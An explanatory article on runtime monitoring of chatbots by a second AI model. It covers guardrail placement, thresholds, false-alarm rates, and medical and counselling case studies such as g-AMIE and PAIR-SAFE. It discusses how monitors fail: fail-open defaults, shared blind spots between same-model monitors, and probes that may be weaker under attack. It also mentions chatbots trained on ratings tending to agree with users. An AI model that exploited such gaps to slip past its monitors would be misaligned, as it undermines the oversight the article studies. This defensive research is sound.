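# Runtime monitoring of a chatbot by a second AI model

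## What a monitor does and how its decisions are measured

Runtime monitoring of a chatbot means using a second AI model to check the conversation while it is under way. The model that writes the replies, or takes actions on the user's behalf, is the main agent, and the model that checks is the monitor. Papers and product manuals also call the monitor a guardrail, a classifier, a judge or a critic. Monitoring differs from other safety work in its timing. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that act during execution, which excludes governance documents and audits of past logs.

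A monitor applies a policy, the written rules for what the main agent may do. It gives each message, reply or action a score, which is a number or rating for how likely or serious a violation is. When the score reaches a set threshold, the system intervenes, for example by blocking the reply. The monitor's errors are misses, which are violations it lets through, and false alarms, which are acceptable content it flags.

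### Origins

Two dialogue systems from 2022 already contain much of the idea. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chatbot that scored its own candidate replies. The model wrote several candidates and then predicted a safety rating for each. The system discarded candidates below a threshold and sent the user the remaining one that ranked highest on a separate quality score. Using one model for both jobs took little extra computation. The model had already processed the conversation and the candidate, so the rating needed only a few more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

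In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a separate rule model for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. The rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, at any point in the dialogue. For each reply, Sparrow produced eight candidates, four of them using web searches. The rule model and a model of human preferences scored all eight, and the user saw the one with the highest combined score. People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. That rate can't be attributed to the runtime check alone, because the rule model had also supplied a training signal for Sparrow. Picking the best of eight is also weaker than blocking, because the user still sees a rule-breaking reply if all eight candidates break a rule.

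### One turn, from message to reply

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot is not allowed to give individual dosing advice, and a user asks whether she can double her sleeping tablets tonight. Where can the monitor step in?

A monitor can check the user's message before the main agent reads it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the manual for the company's NeMo Guardrails software, describes the basic sequence: check the message, refuse and stop if it fails, otherwise generate a reply, check that, and deliver it. The first check makes the user wait longer. A faster arrangement starts the check and the main agent at the same time. If the check finishes first and finds a problem, the software cancels the unfinished reply and sends a refusal, which wastes the text already generated. If the main agent finishes first, the software holds the reply until the check is done. NVIDIA's example assumes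 that 2% of requests are unsafe, so the operator discards the replies to those and saves time on the other 98%. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends the slower order when starting the main agent is too costly or risky.

A check on the user's message alone can't always show whether the reply will break a rule. The question about the tablets leads to no violation if the main agent sends the user to a pharmacist. So the monitor can also read the full draft reply, along with the conversation that led to it, but then the user sees nothing until the whole draft is finished.

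Many chatbots avoid this wait by streaming, which shows the text as the main agent produces it. Checking after every token forces the monitor to judge fragments, while checking only at the end lets the user read the whole reply first. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence instead. The main agent writes its first sentence into a hidden buffer. The monitor checks that sentence while the main agent writes the second, and the software releases each sentence only after it passes. *SentGuard* reports a test on replayed replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with a monitor that needed 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the main agent for each check added 576 milliseconds to a reply. Overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36 milliseconds, the same as a single check at the end, as long as the main agent wrote no faster than 160 tokens a second. Across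 five benchmarks, the monitor caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences. When a later sentence fails, the user may already have seen a harmless-looking opening.

Another way to keep a token-by-token monitor from reacting to fragments is to have it wait until it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) can do this, and the operator can raise the number to make it more tolerant.

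If the main agent can act as well as talk, some checks should run just before it acts. In OpenAI's toolkit, checks on the user's message run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the reply run only for the agent that produces the final output. If an agent in the middle cancels an order, neither check covers the cancellation, so the developer would need to attach a check to the tool that cancels orders.

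### From score to intervention

Scoring and enforcing are separate jobs. Yu and colleagues write the link between them as a one-line rule:

d = 1 if p(unsafe | x, y) ≥ η, otherwise d = 0

Here x is the user's query, y is the reply so far, p is the score the monitor produces, and η is the threshold the operator chooses. When d is 1, ordinary software carries out whatever action should follow.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, gets a number like p from a language model by bringing the monitor to the point where its next word must be "Safe" or "Unsafe" and reading off the probability it assigns to each. The study also tested asking the monitor to state its confidence, which worked much worse. On several datasets, this method caught nothing when false alarms were held to 1%.

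In the pharmacy case the software has a range of interventions to choose from:

- allow the reply, perhaps with a note in the log
- block it, so that the user gets no answer
- replace it with a fixed text, such as a refusal and a phone number
- have it rewritten, as in *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), a system for mental-health chat whose monitor answers either ALLOW or REVISE and sends feedback for the revision
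- pause, which mostly concerns actions: OpenAI's toolkit can stop before a sensitive step, save the state of the run and resume after approval
- hand the conversation over to a person, here a pharmacist

Some rules don't suit automatic enforcement, as Koch shows with the example of a purchasing assistant. "Purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval" is easy to enforce because the rule is precise and the amount is visible before the purchase. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" is hard to enforce automatically, so Koch leaves it to design, audits and human review. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

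Keeping the two jobs apart also lets an operator change the response without changing the monitor. In OpenAI's sample code, the monitor reports only whether a message asks for maths homework, and a separate line of code triggers a stop if it does. The company's guardrails library blocks on a violation by default, but developers can suppress the block and handle the case themselves.

If the monitor fails to run, for example because someone mistyped a model name, OpenAI's library by default reports no violation and the conversation continues. Developers have to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead. An operator who watches only the number of flags would mistake such an outage for a period with few violations. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI's guide instead recommends that the action not run if the review times out or is unavailable.

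### Why not a longer prompt

A cheaper alternative to a monitor is to put the whole policy into the main agent's instructions, but models often fail to follow many instructions at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time and checked the results with fixed programs. With seven constraints, even the strongest model met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes this decline to interference between instructions. Spelling out the structure of the list helped weaker models, but the weakest still failed to satisfy about two-thirds of the instructions in the longest list.

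This argument is weaker than it looks. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of such work, notes that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. If crowding were the only problem, better prompts might be enough.

The other argument is that training on human ratings makes chatbots feel empathic but also inclines them to agree with the user, so a model told both to comfort and to challenge tends to comfort. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes overit, a chatbot that helps people question the beliefs that keep them distressed after a separation. To address this problem, overit makes two model calls on every turn. One writes the reply and sees only the instructions for the current phase of the conversation. The other reads the last three exchanges and checks for five milestones, such as whether the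 user has voiced a core limiting belief. The conversation can't move past its second phase until the user has voiced that belief.

In a trial with 254 adults, distress fell more in the overit group than in a group that only filled in surveys. But the trial didn't compare overit with a single-prompt version, so it doesn't show that the second call caused the larger drop. The case for splitting the work in overit is based on the reasoning about prompts and training.

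### How far apart the two models are

Overit's two calls, one to write and one to check, go to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different prompts, which is the smallest possible separation. Each prompt can contain fewer instructions, but if the model treats a false claim as true while writing, it may well do the same while checking.

A monitor from the same model family as the main agent, but with different weights, provides more distance between the two. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture or training lineage, and the weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An example in NVIDIA's manual pairs a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 main agent with an 8-billion-parameter monitor built on Llama 3.1 and specialised in content safety. Sparrow's rule model was closer to its main agent. The two shared their lower 64 layers, which saved memory,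 and only the rule model's top 16 layers were trained separately.

A designer can also choose a monitor from a different model family than the chatbot's. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), a Llama model writes the therapeutic replies, and models based on Qwen, which comes from a different developer, evaluate them. The stated aim is to prevent evaluator bias, so that improvements don't only reflect one model's preferences.

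A probe is a small classifier that reads the main agent's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the agent computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. It doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it is trained separately but gets all its information about the conversation from the main agent.

A separate monitor small enough to be practical is usually less capable than the main agent. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several detectors on prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They compared probes, a copy of the largest model with only its last layer retrained, and smaller models of the same family. The retrained copy did slightly better than a separate model that adds 25% to the main agent's compute, while adding roughly 4% itself (an illustrative figure, because the real one is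 confidential). The better probes matched a separate model that adds about 2%, and the most efficient of them added almost nothing. On this task, then, detectors built on the main agent needed less compute than separate models that performed about as well. But the test prompts came from attackers who had never seen these detectors, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they are inside the model being attacked.

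### Counting misses and false alarms

Violations are rare in ordinary use, which makes a monitor's error rates easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 break a rule. Its monitor catches 95% of the violations and has a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the acceptable replies. The monitor catches 950 violations and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable replies. Of its 10,940 flags, 950 are correct, or 8.7%.

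The accuracy of this monitor, the share of all replies that it classifies correctly, is 99.0%. A monitor that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. For this reason *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) treats accuracy alone as insufficient and also reports precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of violations caught. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the formula that ties precision to the base rate:

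precision = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

In this notation π is the share of replies that break a rule, s is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. Because 1 − π is close to 1, almost everything depends on f. Lowering it changes the example like this:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 0.38% | 3,796 | 4,746 | 20% |
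| 0.05% | about 500 | about 1,450 | 66% |

The two lower rates come from real systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. The 95% recall and the base rate in the table are assumptions.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, expresses the same limit in terms of a ratio. If 1% of cases are positive, a classifier must be 99 times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one for half its flags to be correct. At the chatbot's base rate of 0.1%, the required ratio is 999. The monitor with a 1% false alarm rate has a ratio of 95, and the one with a 0.05% rate has a ratio of 1,900.

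An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more unsafe texts, sometimes many more. Chegini and colleagues trained a Llama model to reason in writing before it classified text as safe or unsafe. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to limit false alarms to 1%, it caught only 13.8%. Without the written reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same limit, even though reasoning improved accuracy overall. Reasoning pushed the scores towards the extremes, so wrong verdicts looked as certain as right ones. In one case, the score of a harmless input rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

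Such benchmarks contain many borderline cases, so false alarm rates on ordinary traffic should be lower. The base rate also differs between benchmarks and ordinary traffic. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that look for made-up citations, finds that a benchmark's ranking of tools holds at any base rate, but the share of flags that are correct changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 were false alarms.

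A monitor that checks a streamed reply sixteen times has sixteen chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a 1% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, about 15% of acceptable replies would trigger at least one false alarm. The real figure should be lower because successive checks read largely the same text, but the false-alarm rate should still be measured per reply. Yu and colleagues measure it this way and report a rate of 7.41%.

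How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag blocks a reply, the 1% monitor blocks 9,990 harmless replies to stop 950 bad ones. In a cascade, a flag instead sends the reply to a slower, better monitor, which would check the same 10,940 flagged replies, or about 1.1% of the traffic.

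## A medical interviewer whose replies are checked and rewritten

A medical interviewer is less able than some chatbots to keep to its rules by changing the subject, because it must ask about symptoms in detail and work out what they could mean without telling the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues), which Google published in July 2025, describes a system of this kind called g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE). AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research chatbot for medical consultations. Earlier versions gave diagnoses and treatment plans to patient actors, who play a patient from a script. In real care, regulation generally reserves such decisions for licensed professionals, so g-AMIE only takes the patient's history. A physician then reads the case and decides what to tell the patient.

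### One rule and three phases

The policy has a single rule, which is to give no individualized medical advice during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues count two things as such advice:

- a diagnosis, meaning a specific condition named on the basis of this patient's symptoms, history or test results
- a recommendation for management, meaning a treatment, medicine, lifestyle change, test, referral or other step tailored to this patient

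This definition would cover telling a patient with stomach pain to stop taking ibuprofen, but not a general remark that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach.

The main agent runs the interview in three phases. In the first, it asks about the main complaint, how it developed, other symptoms and the patient's medical and personal history. Before each reply, it updates a written summary of what it has learned and uses this to decide whether to keep asking. It moves to the second phase once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on turns. There, it revises the list at every turn and asks questions to help distinguish between the diagnoses. In the third phase, it reads a summary back to the patient, asks for corrections, invites any remaining questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

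This makes the rule harder to follow in two phases. In the second phase, the main agent's prompt contains the diagnoses it must keep from the patient. In the third, the patient is invited to ask questions at a point when they are likely to ask what is wrong.

### The guardrail agent

The main agent's instructions already forbid advice. Vedadi and colleagues consider this insufficient, because worried patients may press for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. They added a monitor, the guardrail agent, which screens every reply before the patient sees it. If the guardrail agent finds advice, it revises the reply, with at most three attempts per turn to keep the wait short.

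The monitor in PAIR-SAFE sends back feedback for a revision, but the monitor in g-AMIE rephrases the reply itself, according to Google's own summary of the work, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025). After its first rewrite, the g-AMIE monitor is therefore judging its own text.

The guardrail agent is a prompted monitor that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. Its prompt contains the definition of advice and a set of worked examples (few-shot prompting). The team needed labelled conversations to choose the examples and compare prompts, but none existed for this task. So three medical students each labelled the same 100 dialogues, with 1,309 turns, from an earlier study in which AMIE talked with patient actors. They rated every turn on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" individualized advice.

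The three students agreed 80% of the time. The two who agreed most often did so more than 90% of the time, and the team averaged their ratings to produce the reference labels. The team put eleven turns in the prompt as examples, six without advice and five with it. On the rest of the data, the monitor's accuracy was 95.96%.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well the monitor protects patients, and Vedadi and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately. If one turn in ten contained advice, a monitor that missed 40% of the violations and never raised a false alarm would be 96% accurate but would protect patients poorly. A monitor that caught every violation and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the acceptable turns would also be about 96% accurate, but patients would hardly notice its errors.

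The accuracy figure may also be too high. The team used the same labelled data to compare prompts and to measure accuracy, and the reference labels leave out one student's judgments. The dialogues came from a version of AMIE that was free to give advice, and violations are probably harder to spot when the main agent has been told not to give it.

Vedadi and colleagues do not say, in the main text or the appendices, what the patient receives if the third rewrite still contains advice. The software could send that rewrite anyway or replace it with a fixed refusal.

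### What three rewrites can fix

An example with invented numbers can show how much that gap matters. Suppose 20% of the main agent's drafts contain advice and the monitor misses 10% of those. For simplicity, assume also that the monitor raises no false alarms, that every rewrite is as likely to contain advice as the original draft, and that each check's result is independent of earlier ones.

At the first check, 80% of drafts are clean and go out. Another 2% contain advice that the monitor misses, so they go out too. The monitor catches the remaining 18% and rewrites them, and the same proportions apply again:

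| Text being checked | Share of turns that get this far | Advice missed and sent | Advice caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 100% | 2.00% | 18.00% |
| First rewrite | 18.00% | 0.36% | 3.24% |
| Second rewrite | 3.24% | 0.06% | 0.58% |
| Third rewrite | 0.58% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

In symbols, if v is the share of drafts that violate the rule and m is the share of violations that the monitor misses, then a draft is caught with probability c = v(1 − m), and the share of turns that deliver a missed violation is

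vm(1 + c + c² + c³)

These numbers give a result of 2.4%. The missing fallback would matter in only about 0.1% of turns, the ones that still fail the fourth check.

Allowing more rewrites would leave the 2.4% rate almost unchanged. A violation the monitor misses goes straight to the patient, so later rewrites can't fix it. Each rewrite also gives the monitor another chance to miss advice, which adds a few violations. Replacing every flagged draft with a fixed refusal would lower the rate to 2.0%, but the patient would get more refusals, which is presumably why a designer would prefer rewriting. Halving the monitor's miss rate to 5% would lower the 2.4% to 1.2%.

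Even a small rate of missed violations per turn adds up over a conversation. The dialogues the students labelled averaged about 13 turns. At 2.4% per turn, again assuming independence, about 27% of conversations of that length would contain at least one missed violation.

The independence assumption is doubtful. A rewrite might be less likely to contain advice than the original, because the monitor has just identified the problem, or more likely, because some questions invite advice however the reply is worded. If half of all rewrites still contained advice, missed violations would rise to 3.5% of turns, and the share still caught at the fourth check would rise from 0.1% to 1.6%, making the fallback much more important.

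Both of g-AMIE's agents run on Gemini 2.0 Flash with different prompts, so they may make the same mistakes, and the same may be true of overit's two calls. If the model does not classify a certain kind of remark as advice, the check could miss nearly every remark of that kind, and the rewriting loop would not start for the ones it missed.

### The study with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the whole system in a simulated clinic with 60 scenarios. A patient actor played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians. The other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who often work under some physician supervision. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis, but they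 had scripted instructions to raise concerns and ask questions, including about diagnoses. Independent physicians then rated the transcripts.

| Who took the history | Gave no individualized advice | Definitely gave it |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% (54 of 60) | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% (55 of 60) | 5% |
| Primary care physicians | 71.7% (43 of 60) | 15% |

g-AMIE and the group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants differed by only one in the number of consultations where they gave advice. The rater found just one piece of advice in most of those consultations, while some physicians gave as many as four.

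Many of the slips were arguable. In one, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a recommendation tailored to the patient or part of taking a history. A physician committed a much clearer violation by telling a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine that blood work was on order and that the dose needed adjusting. Only one rater judged each consultation, even though the medical students had disagreed fairly often about the same question. With 60 cases and one opinion on each, a rate of 90% could easily have come out several points higher or lower.

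The physicians' lower score doesn't show that they are worse at following rules in practice. Vedadi and colleagues point out that medical training links history-taking to diagnosis and physicians are used to giving advice when they see fit. None of the clinicians had trained for this unusual way of working. They also had no monitor to screen their messages and rewrite the bad ones before the actor saw them.

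The rule did not seem to make g-AMIE a worse interviewer. It covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians. But it is unclear how much of its 90% rate is due to the monitor, because Vedadi and colleagues did not test g-AMIE without the guardrail agent or report how many drafts the monitor rewrote. The main agent might have reached nearly the same rate from its instructions alone, or it might have given advice in half the conversations. An easy way to find out would be to save the first drafts and have the raters judge them along with the replies that g-AMIE sent.

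An automated rater also judged the transcripts, and it favoured g-AMIE more strongly on this rule than the physicians did. That rater also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its ratings add little independent evidence, especially if models give higher scores to text from similar models.

### Later systems with a second model

A later Google study did test its system without the second model. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes AI co-clinician, which talks to patients over live video. One model, the Talker, speaks with the patient. Another, the Clinical Planner, tracks symptoms and possible diagnoses and steers the Talker towards questions or examinations it has left out. In a study where physicians in training played patients in 20 scenarios, the full system scored much higher than the Talker alone on many measures of consultation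 quality.

This is good evidence that a second model can improve a medical conversation, but it doesn't fill the gap in the g-AMIE study. The Planner contributes clinical reasoning as well as supervision, so the gain could come entirely from better questions. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) also describes the Planner checking that the Talker stays within safe clinical boundaries, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those checks separately.

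Live speech also makes g-AMIE's kind of check difficult, because patients notice even a short silence. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a video version of AMIE in which the Talker answers at once, using the latest notes from the Planner. The Planner updates those notes in the background, with at most one round of deep reasoning every 10 seconds. It can correct the course of the conversation, but it does not check each sentence before the Talker says it.

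Other designers have kept the check before release. In Nasarian, Neog and colleagues' *CareGuardAI* (2026), a controller first reads the patient's question and can tell the answering model what to leave out. When a woman six months pregnant asks about aspirin, the controller tells the model not to prescribe. An evaluator then decides whether to release the answer. The early instruction should reduce the number of bad drafts, which lowers v in the loop above but does not change the monitor's miss rate.

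### The physician's review as a second check

After a g-AMIE conversation ends, another agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician reviews both alongside the transcript and can edit them. The patient receives the message only if the physician approves it; otherwise, the physician asks for another consultation. This review can't stop any advice the monitor let through during the conversation, because the patient has already read it.

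In the study, the 20 reviewers were more experienced primary care physicians. They approved 93.3% of the messages g-AMIE had drafted, with or without edits. A review took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, although the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study.

The physicians' edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, and they made it worse in 21.7%. Independent raters also judged that the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The edits may have helped so little partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, which left more room to do harm than good. An automated rating found that g-AMIE had put the correct condition first in 81.7% of cases. The physicians had no special training for the task, and some complained that the software offered too few ways to follow up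 with a patient. They did reliably correct details that g-AMIE had made up, which a reader can check against the transcript. There is more room for disagreement about the right diagnosis or next test.

One case shows how the review can help and the drawback the rule can have. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. Near the end of the chat, she mentioned vomiting something that looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE replied that this "can be a sign of something significant". It then declined to recommend tests or discuss whether she might have cancer, and finally told her to expect instructions by email. The reviewing physician added a warning to the message that she should go to the hospital if the vomiting came back, and not wait for her tests.

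Telling her this during the chat would have counted as a recommendation for management under the policy. A monitor that blocked it would have been working correctly, and the block would not have counted as a miss or a false alarm. But a real patient would not have received the warning until a physician got to her case. An operator could make an exception for emergency advice, but the monitor would then have to apply a more complicated rule.

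### A physician watching live

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, moved AMIE from actors to real patients and had a physician watch every conversation as it happened. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The physician followed on a shared screen and could stop the chat for any of four reasons:

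- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant distress caused by the interaction with the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

No physician stopped a conversation. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about g-AMIE's monitor. The version of AMIE in the clinic ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 models, and Brodeur and colleagues describe no guardrail agent. Unlike g-AMIE, this version also had no rule against giving advice, and near the end of the chat it presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor.

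Even for AMIE itself, zero stops in 100 conversations doesn't rule out problems. If 3% of such conversations warranted a stop, 100 in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The study also left out many of the riskier cases. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or whose main complaint concerned mental health. Two more patients were not counted because one of these subjects came up during the chat. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing the system's limits.

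The physicians spoke up three times without stopping the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE after it treated a past operation as a future one. The first two remarks concerned emergencies, as did the warning the reviewer had to add in the coffee-grounds case. Counting every remark as an intervention would have given a rate of three in 100.

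Live supervision takes a physician's full attention for each conversation. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) mentions g-AMIE's later review as another possible arrangement. Physicians can then read cases when they have time, but the review only works if they do read them. In the clinic study, doctors received AMIE's transcript and summary before the patient's appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to look at either. g-AMIE guards against this by holding back the diagnosis and plan until a physician approves the message.

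## A counselling chatbot scored against a clinical rubric

The monitor in g-AMIE checks each reply for one thing it must not contain. This works less well for counselling, where a reply can be poor without containing anything forbidden. *PAIR-SAFE*, by Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, first appeared in January 2026 and now covers newer models. It instead uses a monitor called the Judge, which scores each draft on a scale designed for human counsellors, and the scores determine whether the verdict is ALLOW or REVISE.

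### The scale

The scale is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking or smoking. The counsellor tries to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing, which are called change talk. Clients' arguments for staying the same are called sustain talk.

Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, describe how a trained coder applies the scale to a recording. The coder rates the conversation as a whole from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

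- cultivating change talk: how actively the counsellor encourages the client to talk in favour of changing
- softening sustain talk: how well the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons not to change
- partnership: how far the counsellor shares power and treats the client as the expert
- empathy: how much effort the counsellor makes to grasp the client's point of view

The coder also counts certain behaviours, including questions and reflections. A reflection hands back what the client has just said. If a client is angry about a relative's third speeding ticket, "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection. "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one, because it adds meaning. Formulas turn the counts into summary scores:

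- reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections / questions
- share of complex reflections = complex reflections / all reflections
- MI-adherent statements = affirmations + attempts to seek collaboration + statements that emphasise the client's autonomy
- MI-non-adherent statements = persuasion without permission + confrontation

For good practice, Moyers and colleagues suggest two reflections per question and an average score of 4 across partnership and empathy. They base these levels on expert opinion.

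### Where the thresholds come from

The Judge is a prompted monitor whose instructions define each measure in about a sentence. It returns ratings and counts for the four most recent turns. If any measure falls short of its threshold, the main agent receives prewritten feedback for that measure, with two worked examples. In the main experiments, the agent can rewrite its reply once per turn. *PAIR-SAFE* does not name the model that runs the Judge, so readers cannot tell how different that model is from the main agents.

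To set the thresholds, Kim and colleagues had the Judge score 259 human counselling sessions, 155 good and 104 bad. Each threshold is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The last column below gives the Judge's scores for GPT-6-Sol, one of the main agents, when it worked without a monitor.

| Measure | Bad human sessions | Good human sessions | Midpoint | GPT-6-Sol, no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
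| Cultivating change talk | 1.95 | 3.08 | 2.52 | 3.99 |
| Softening sustain talk | 1.83 | 3.40 | 2.62 | 4.01 |
| Partnership | 2.11 | 3.69 | 2.90 | 4.55 |
| Empathy | 2.07 | 3.62 | 2.85 | 4.63 |
| Reflections per question | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.19 |

Every test conversation starts from one of the 259 sessions, so Kim and colleagues left that session out when they calculated the thresholds for that conversation. Otherwise the session would have helped to set the thresholds for its own continuation. The precaution is sensible but has little effect, since dropping one session moves the midpoint for partnership by less than 0.02 points.

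The choice of sessions matters more. *What Makes a Good Counselor?* (Pérez-Rosas, Wu and colleagues, 2019) collected them from YouTube and Vimeo, partly by searching for phrases such as "how not to do MI". The videos are demonstrations and student role-play, and in many of the bad ones the counsellor is probably making mistakes on purpose. Such sessions are easy to recognise. The paper's classifiers, built from features such as word patterns, told good sessions from bad ones with up to 88% accuracy. The Judge also separated them clearly, but that is weak evidence that it can tell a decent reply from a slightly better one.

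The same collection allows a rough check on the Judge's counting. Two students whom Pérez-Rosas and colleagues had trained in the scale counted 1,981 questions and 1,180 reflections in the sessions. The Judge's averages imply totals of about 2,430 questions and 1,220 reflections. Its total for reflections is close to the students', but it counted 23% more questions. This may be because its prompt leaves out the rule that human coders follow of counting at most one question per turn. Some of the error should cancel out, because the thresholds come from the Judge's own counts.

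### A generic judge and a specific one

Kim and colleagues considered it too risky to test the system on people in distress, so they simulated the users. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted the client's emotions, beliefs, symptoms and recurring stories from each human session. A simulator then played a client with that profile. The simulator and the main agent both received the first third of the real transcript and continued it for at most 40 turns. The main agent was also told which behaviour the original counsellor had been working towards.

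*PAIR-SAFE* compares three settings, with 259 conversations in each: no judge, a generic judge, and the rubric Judge. For GPT-6-Sol, the test statistics are consistent with about 154 conversations per setting, which makes the results a little less precise. The generic judge's prompt asked whether the latest reply was appropriate, empathetic and helpful. The generic judge ordered revisions to 0.39% of replies, compared with 32.67% for the rubric Judge. The paper does not link either rate to a particular main agent.

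Kim and colleagues conclude that a generic judge relies on surface impressions and lets through replies that violate therapeutic principles. The gap is large, but the two judges differ in more than how specific their instructions are. The generic judge decides whether a reply is good enough and is instructed not to demand a revision for minor stylistic flaws. The rubric Judge only supplies numbers, and a shortfall on any measure triggers a revision. *PAIR-SAFE* lists eight kinds of feedback, each for a different shortfall. If each applied to 5% of replies, independently of the others, 34% of replies would need at least one correction.

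A fairer comparison would have the generic judge rate replies from 1 to 5 and set its threshold so that it also flagged about a third of them. Any remaining difference in the quality of the rewrites would then be stronger evidence of the rubric's effect.

The generic judge also probably didn't miss many violations. Without a monitor, GPT-6-Sol persuaded or confronted the user about once in 200 turns, and the rubric Judge did not reduce this rate. Most of the Judge's corrections must therefore have been for something the reply lacked, such as an affirmation. Whether letting such a reply through counts as a miss depends on the policy, and the generic judge had never been told to require affirmations.

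### Gains on the Judge's own scores

Kim and colleagues tested five main agents. The table shows how much the Judge's scores changed compared with no monitor, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Main agent | MI-adherent statements | Partnership | Empathy | Cultivating change talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.81 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
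| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.17 | 1.01 | 0.54 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.11 | −0.39 |

Partnership scores improved with all five models. Scores for cultivating change talk, the main aim of motivational interviewing, fell with three models and barely changed with Qwen3-8B. They rose slightly with GPT-6-Sol, but that gain could be noise, because GPT-6-Sol's scores on this measure differed by 0.28 between having no judge and having a judge that revised only 0.39% of replies, which are almost the same setting.

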